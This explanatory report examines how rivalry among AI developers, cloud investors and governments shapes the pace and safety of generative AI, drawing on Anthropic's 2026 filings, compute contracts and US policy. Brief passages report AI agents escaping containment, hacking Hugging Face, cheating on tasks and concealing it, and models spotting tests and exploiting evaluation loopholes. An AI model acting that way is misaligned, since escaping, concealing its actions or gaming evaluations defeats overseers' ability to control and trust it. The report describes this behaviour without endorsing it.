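# How competition among technology companies, start-ups and governments shapes generative AI and its safety

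## Who competes to build generative AI, and how a model reaches the public

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or other content. Most of it relies on large models, which are networks of simple processing units. Training on very large datasets sets the strengths of the connections between these units. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and they store what the model has learned. The technology reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI now competes with Google, Anthropic and many other companies, and governments increasingly treat the outcome of this competition as economically and strategically important.

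This rivalry matters for safety because caution takes time. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence of their long-term effect is limited. A "race" here is a competition with an extra reward for arriving before rivals, and the word does not imply that safety must suffer.

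### The competitors

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running models. Because of these requirements, there are very few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

Cloud and platform companies already own much of the computing power used for AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent it out, and they want AI to increase demand for their data centres and keep customers using their products. Of the three, Google is involved in the most parts of the business. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, a commentary on the industry's finances, Pejic (2026) points out that Google owns its chips, cloud, models and routes to customers, from search to smartphones. Microsoft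 and Amazon make heavy use of models from other companies.

Chip makers profit whichever AI developer wins, as long as demand for their chips lasts. Many developers train their models on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), though they can also use Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quotes an executive at CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia processors, as saying that "99% of the market" wants Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is CoreWeave's main supplier and a key investor in it, so he is not a neutral source.

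OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest start-ups that train their own models, although investors value each at more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI has the stronger consumer business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share, according to Pejic. Both companies need capital and compute to stay at the frontier. In 2026, demand for Claude's coding and office tools surprised Anthropic, which rushed to secure computing capacity from SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

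These companies also declare aims other than making money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company's legal form requires it to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz's critical commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that interpretation is right, Anthropic would have to move fast to achieve its mission as well as to make a profit.

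A much larger group of start-ups builds on models that other companies have trained. They pay for access, then add an interface, specialist data and industry knowledge. They want cheap, reliable models from suppliers who stay out of their market, but suppliers sometimes enter it. The Information described Anthropic's Claude Finance as a looming threat to Rogo and Hebbia, two start-ups that sell AI tools to financial firms, even as revenue at both was rising.

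Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run them. The strongest are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models and Moonshot AI with Kimi. Publishing the weights can attract users and outside programmers whom a newcomer would struggle to win with a paid service, and it puts pressure on companies that charge for access. Followers also benefit from distillation, which is training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can shorten how long a leader stays ahead.

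Governments take part as funders, buyers and regulators. Fortune (2026) reported that the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi are among Anthropic's backers. Many states also run their own programmes. A government's aims can conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused. By August the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counted this plan among the things that could slow the race.

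### Investor, supplier and rival at once

One company often holds several of these roles towards the same start-up. Anthropic offers the clearest view, because its stock-market filing disclosed the contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, sorted the largest US technology companies by their dealings with it. Four of them have invested:

| Company | Investor in Anthropic | Supplier of compute | Sells Claude to its own cloud customers | Has a competing model |
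|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Gemini) |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Indirectly, through clouds that use its chips | No | No frontier rival |

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete for the same customers. Yet Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which took the figure from the amended filing of November 2026. Anthropic owes that minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. When a business picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a customer for its model but still gains as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier.

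SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The chip supplier Broadcom has also become a lender. According to the contracts Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, it agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the rent on its equipment, with interest at 9% a year in normal conditions.

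Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot use a shareholder vote to push Anthropic into an early release. But their financing terms could make money harder to get if Anthropic chose to grow more slowly. Up to $20 billion more from Google depends partly on revenue targets, and up to $15 billion from Amazon becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. The revenue targets have apparently not limited its funding so far, as Zinner notes that, by Anthropic's account, the company has historically exceeded them.

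### The rivalry since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Google and Amazon began to finance Anthropic under agreements from 2023 and 2024, and governments held a first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. OpenAI's o1 model started a competition in 2024 to build "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and that July both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in little more than a year, by Fortune's figures, and overtook OpenAI's. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, escaped a contained environment and hacked Hugging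 Face, a platform for sharing models. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, called for slower development, though Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance about the other. Two months later Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, but commentators disagree about the order. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two start-ups, calls Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck", with their best public models tied on an independent index of capability. Pejic considers Anthropic and Google the two real contenders, because OpenAI has heavier losses and no comparable access to public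 capital.

### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish six stages in a model's development and public use: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release and monitoring. The stages often overlap, and different companies may carry out different stages.

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. Staff remove duplicates and harmful material, and they can also remove private details and dangerous knowledge. A team in a hurry can filter less, but this is hard to fix later because the next stage, pre-training, builds the contents of the data into the model. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers can skip less work at this stage, so to finish sooner they mainly need more chips, which is part of the reason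 they compete so hard for compute.

Post-training makes the base model usable. People compare its answers, and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, software can check the answer and supply the reward. Developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A fixed launch date can end this cycle early or tempt a company to relax the specification.

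Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous abilities and faults before release. Evaluators measure what the model can do, and "red teams" simulate attacks on it. This work is probably the most vulnerable to deadline pressure, because the company already has a product it could sell and a rival may launch while it runs further checks. Quick tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Independent evaluators need access as well as time. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's.

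Developers should use test results to choose a model's safeguards, the measures that lower its risk. Besides refusal training, these include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on access, and security against theft. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A developer short of time might instead launch with fewer safeguards, or with crude filters it intends to improve later.

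A company may release a model in steps. It may first use the model internally, where outsiders see little of what it does, and this use can begin before the checks for a public launch are complete. Customers then get access through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. If many products depend on one model, a fault that the testers missed can appear in all of them, but the developer can still monitor how people use the model and correct or withdraw it. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies that others run, and users can remove safeguards more easily, so an error in testing is more serious.

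A launch deadline does not directly remove monitoring, which starts after launch. But a company that has moved its engineers to the next model has fewer people to study how the previous one fails.

### Four meanings of safety

People who argue about AI safety often have different harms in mind. Misuse means deliberately using a working model to do harm. Criminals already use generative AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people without their consent. Some of these abilities are also useful for defence. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which could help an attacker exploit them or an engineer fix them. According to Martin, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build bioweapons.

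Generative AI can cause harm even when the user means none. A model may invent a fact, write faulty code or recommend the wrong course of action. These errors are more dangerous in agents, which act on them before a person can intervene. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques reduce such failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Training a model to refuse weapons requests does not prevent errors such as recommending the wrong dose for a patient.

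Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence predating December 2025 that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Martin writes that in the Hugging Face hack some months later, OpenAI "effectively lost control" of its agents, which broke out to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. This was narrower than loss of control as defined here, but the escape and concealment happened outside a laboratory exercise.

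A sector's ethical duties are the obligations that a field such as medicine places on everyone who works in it, whatever tools they use. The main ones are consent, privacy and fairness. A hospital that feeds patients' records into a model without permission wrongs those patients even if every answer is correct. Models tend to perform worse in languages with little presence online, so a service that works well in English may fail patients who speak other languages, and the failure can go unnoticed. Tests of frontier risks rarely cover these duties. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to focus on risks from the most capable models. Different kinds of safety can also conflict. To detect misuse, a developer may have to inspect what users type, but a clinic may have promised its patients that no outsider will read it.

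## How private investment sets the pace and direction of development

Companies that train frontier models spend most of their money long before they earn it back. A company raises capital to buy or rent compute, and signs contracts for much of it years before the data centres open. Only large and growing revenue can cover these contracts, so the company has to release better models often and find new kinds of customers. Strong sales increase its valuation, which lets it raise more capital and sign for more compute. A delay at almost any step costs money, even for a company that is careful about safety.

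### Capital becomes compute

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have the highest capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of the four companies' results (Fitzgerald, 2026). The forecasts they have given investors add up to $720-740 billion for the whole year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts that at nearly three times the level of two years ago.

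| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175-185 billion | $195-205 billion |
| Meta | $115-135 billion | $135-145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

Not all of this spending is for generative AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and even that business does more than run AI models. Google, however, told investors that the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI. Microsoft lowered its spending guidance by $5 billion between July and October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

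The four companies used to pay for such projects easily out of their profits, but that is changing. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was about $62 billion over the year to September 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates is 70% less than a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had also promised $924 billion in future purchases, and in June it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The companies expect to spend still more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

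Chips also age quickly. Google expects its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its recent infrastructure investment, to last six years. If a developer holds back a model for six months and the owner of the chips leaves them idle, the owner loses about a twelfth of their useful life. The owner can usually find another customer because demand for computing capacity is high, but that customer may well be a rival of the developer that waited.

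Start-ups have less cash, and their compute bills are growing faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

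A start-up that orders too little compute in advance has to buy more later at a higher price. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended stock-market filing that Anthropic blamed mainly two items: a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity booked for several years. If You's estimate is right, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter was at the higher price. The company now plans to replace such capacity with its own data centres, a strategy Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Signing early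 costs less per chip, but it commits a company to paying for capacity before the growth it expects has happened.

### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic's filing of November 2026 shows how large these commitments have become. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

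$895.4 billion ÷ (4 × $16.96 billion) ≈ 13.2 years of revenue

This ratio makes the strain look worse than it is, and it means little on its own because revenue is growing so fast. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.38 billion, and the same commitments would have equalled 162 years of revenue at that rate. The payments are also spread over two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion is scheduled through 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. Excluding these lowers the figure to about ten years. Anthropic also pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so if a data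 centre is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

However, the $895.4 billion excludes another $150-175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under compute arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. If sales stopped growing, a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would not quite cover the $69.8 billion due within twelve months of September 2026, and Anthropic must also pay salaries and other costs.

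Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's sales rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay the next year's commitments twice, and it raised more by listing its shares in November. It could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months, but it might not be able to afford several years of flat sales.

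Investors expect more growth than the contracts require. Payments under the contracts average about $105 billion a year through 2030, roughly one and a half times revenue at the third-quarter rate. But PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private investments, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation of May 2026 assumed revenue of $345-450 billion in 2030, or five to nearly seven times that rate. A company could therefore pay all its bills and still badly disappoint its shareholders, including many of its staff.

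### Why revenue needs frequent releases

Anthropic's bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a serious threat to the company's profit margins if demand slows. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from services that charge by use, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. A business that pays by use can send its next request to another company's model, often with few changes to its software.

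Anthropic attributed its revenue growth to new models and products that widened use. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz connects to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, and one quarter of data is not enough to separate the two effects. Still, a company committed to a data centre contract for years can evidently see its sales weaken within months of a rival's good release.

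Stock-market listings add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. The people she quotes disagree about whether companies can scale AI safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left over safety concerns, does not believe they can and wants them to stop using their computing power to improve models. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks people can work out how to do it. Others she quotes expect legal liability to discipline companies that sell unsafe products. Liability would also affect companies' finances, but lawsuits usually come long after the revenue from an early launch.

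### Investors that are also suppliers

Much of the capital comes from companies that sell compute. In a cloud-for-equity deal, a cloud company invests in a start-up, which promises to spend money on the investor's cloud. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

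These deals give the start-up both cash and scarce chips. The cloud company gets a large customer for data centres it has yet to build, a stake that may gain in value, and an order it can show its own shareholders. Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money returns to it as sales. This is partly right, but Anthropic promised to pay Microsoft six times the maximum Microsoft had agreed to invest, so most of the money must come from customers or other investors. The cloud company risks building for a customer that later cannot pay. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, in addition to its minimum payments to Google, and it owes these amounts even if the capacity goes unused, as Sean notes.

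OpenAI depended even more on a single investor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025, in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, which was a major shareholder, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and a seller of competing AI products.

Such an investor rarely needs a vote to have influence. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. On paper, this structure protects a decision to delay a model better than the usual one does. But a vote by the trustees cannot cancel a contract that charges for unused capacity, or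 remove the revenue targets and compute milestones attached to some of the company's funding.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend a large share of the investment on the investor's cloud, and that investors had obtained various rights to consultation, exclusivity and a share of revenue. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder to change supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

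Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked the narrower question of whether the partnerships counted as mergers that it could investigate. It decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not. In March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but stressed that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Both authorities were concerned with competition, so they did not study whether the financing had hurried any release. Their findings also predate the much larger contracts of 2026.

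Large companies also absorb start-ups, sometimes without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its technology. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. In July 2025 OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, collapsed, reportedly in part because of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, for about $2.4 billion. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. The effect of such deals on the pace of development is unclear, because they can remove an independent competitor but also move a skilled team to a company with far more compute.

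### Which work attracts the money

Business customers account for most of Anthropic's growth. PitchBook puts their share of its business at 80%, and Axios credited the company's lead in mid-2026 largely to its early focus on them. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the preceding year. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A developer can therefore earn more by helping a bank or a software company automate more tasks than by improving a free chatbot.

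Coding has attracted especially large sums. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $4.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2025. It estimated healthcare spending at about $1.5 billion, with software that writes up clinical visits as the largest category. The firm gains if people think this market is big, but the order of the categories is plausible. Buyers can judge coding tools with the same automatic checks that help developers train models on code. Coding agents also use a lot of compute per task, which brings in more revenue where customers pay by use. In healthcare, administrative tools are easier to sell than diagnostic ones because they usually face fewer rules and their mistakes are less dangerous.

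AI companies also use coding tools to build their next models, and this use matters more for the pace of development. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Because coding agents speed up a developer's research as well as earning revenue, they would attract investment even if customers paid less for them.

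Commercial demand probably leaves some useful work underfunded. A hospital network may pay for better notes in English, but speakers of a language with few wealthy buyers have no comparable way to pay for a model that can interpret symptoms described in their language. Tests for rare, catastrophic failures have no obvious customer. Governments and charities can fund such work, but developers still have to assign it staff and chips that could otherwise produce revenue.

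### Open-weight models, prices and release dates

Cloud companies compete to offer open-weight models cheaply, which pushes prices towards the cost of running them. Developers of closed models can charge much more than that only for tasks their models do clearly better, or for extras such as support and security. The premium on a task shrinks once an open-weight model does it well enough.

How long a developer can charge a premium for its model depends on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of models tuned to well-known tests. Businesses also do not switch as soon as a cheaper model catches up. Even so, if the lag is about three months, a developer that delays a launch by six weeks could lose much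 of the time when its model has no cheap substitute.

Anthropic's accounts show some pressure on prices. Lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about a tenth, to $5.4 billion. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may explain the reductions. The accounts do not show how much of the pressure came from open-weight models rather than from OpenAI or Google, and a developer may also cut prices because its models have become cheaper to run.

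Mills writes that to profit from their investment, frontier developers must, among other things, keep customers away from open-weight suppliers. She adds that some people consider open models a safer alternative. Customers can run them on their own machines, which helps with privacy but not against misuse. A closed developer can respond mainly by releasing a stronger model sooner or by cutting the cost of its existing models. Meta has told investors that its Muse AI takes a great deal of computing power to run and that it expects to improve its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Such efficiency research does not necessarily make frontier models more capable, but it lets more people use the capabilities those models already have.

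### How much of the money reaches safety research

Developers often answer that the same capital pays for safety work. This argument has some merit, because researchers need access to the most capable models to study them, and those models cost billions of dollars to build and run. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion funding round in May 2026, it listed safety research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), first among the uses of the money, ahead of compute and products. It gave no amount for any of them.

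Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can follow the pace of their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13-20 July. Research and development led by AI systems took about 12%.

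You's estimate implies a rough upper limit on how much Anthropic spent on compute for safety work. If all of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter had gone to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $600 million of it. The true amount must be well below that, because serving customers takes much of the compute. It could still be a large sum for a field of research, and it probably would not be available without commercial investment. But it is a small share, about 6% of the research compute at a company that makes safety its declared purpose.

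The six percent figure is an imperfect measure. Some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, so counting staff might give a higher share. The share also depends on what a company counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company might include that work and another might not. The figure also covers only a single week, so it doesn't show a trend. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace, which suggests that it sees the current split as partly a result of competition. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the stock-market filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

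A developer that wants to give safety research more compute has to take it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits how much service customers may lose. In this model, taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but everyone waits longer for the benefits of the finished technology. Taking it from customers does not change the timetable, and is the better choice if customers would gain a lot once the most advanced systems were complete, because delay would then do more harm.

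Gan then assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These probabilities are illustrative, not forecasts, and the results depend on how much safety researchers learn from additional compute. The model also assumes that a regulator imposes the shift. A company that acted alone would turn away paying customers while its compute bills stayed the same, and those customers could go to a competitor that hadn't moved its compute.

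Some of the money reaches safety researchers outside the companies. Employees of frontier developers have become rich through their shares and give some of that wealth away. Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge for its matching programme alone, though it does not disclose in its accounts how much goes to AI safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names these employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that other major donors are also heavily invested in AI. A crash in AI valuations could therefore cut the budgets of independent safety groups just when developers were also looking for savings. Mills reports that there are already doubts about whether outside evaluators are independent enough, partly because they share some investors and donors with the companies they examine.

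## How governments speed up and steer development

Private investors pay for most of the growth in generative AI, but governments influence what companies can do with the money. Governments decide which countries may buy the best chips and how soon a new data centre can get power. They also buy AI, and as large customers they can demand changes to a model's safeguards.

### Subsidies and public compute

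The table lists some large public programmes, with the amounts that each government announced.

| Government | Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $39 billion | Chip factories in the US |
| China | National chip fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | A domestic chip industry |
| China | National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Stakes in AI companies |
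| European Union | InvestAI fund for "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | Very large computing centres |
| United Arab Emirates (Abu Dhabi) | Government Digital Strategy 2025-2027 | 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) | AI in public services |

Most of these sums cover several years, and the European plan also relies on private partners. The sums total about $120 billion, a little over half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent in the third quarter of 2026.

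Money for chip factories does little for developers in the short run, because a factory takes years to build. Public compute sooner helps universities and start-ups that could not otherwise train large models. The EU already gives them time on its supercomputers through centres called AI Factories. Each of its planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips, within the range developers use to train a frontier model. But many users would probably share each one, whereas a frontier developer can devote a whole site to one model.

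The United States mainly makes it cheaper and quicker for companies to build data centres. A tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it, which leaves them more cash to build with. In the same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

The United Arab Emirates offers foreign developers land, energy and capital. G42, a state-backed technology company in Abu Dhabi, is building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is due to use part of it. An American developer that cannot find enough power at home can expand there. But the campus needs American chips, and the US government decides how many it gets. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that the company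 met security and reporting requirements.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules of 2023 rely largely on a measure called total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H200 chip, the calculation is:

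989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a US licence for export to China. Nvidia therefore designed a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, but that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000, including the H200. Among other conditions, it capped shipments to China at half the volume going to US customers.

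Chinese developers can hardly plan data centres around American chips because the rules change so often. The Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products, which helps domestic suppliers such as Huawei. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and its engineers put much of their effort into reducing the traffic between them. The export controls probably slowed the company down, but they also gave it a strong reason to find more efficient training methods, which it published for anyone to use.

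### Lighter rules and the fight over state laws

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy. States kept passing their own AI laws. A developer that sells nationwide may have to follow the strictest of them everywhere, because running a different version of a product in each state is expensive.

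Many AI companies want Congress to pre-empt (override) these laws with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would replace state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

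A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress blocks it. But they have less reason to spend heavily preparing for a rule that may not last.

The EU has also moved towards lighter rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Frontier developers spend little on compliance compared with compute, so lighter rules probably matter to them mainly when stricter rules would delay a release or force them to withdraw a product.

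### What the Pentagon wants to buy

Public purchasing affects models more directly than most subsidies do, because the buyer can write what it wants into the contract. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended.

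Hegseth wanted the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. This gives an advantage to developers that release often and help the military install each update. The deadline leaves little time for the military's own checks. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

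He also told officials to add the phrase "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. This meant that suppliers could no longer forbid lawful uses.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The Pentagon objected to a clause in Anthropic's terms that barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

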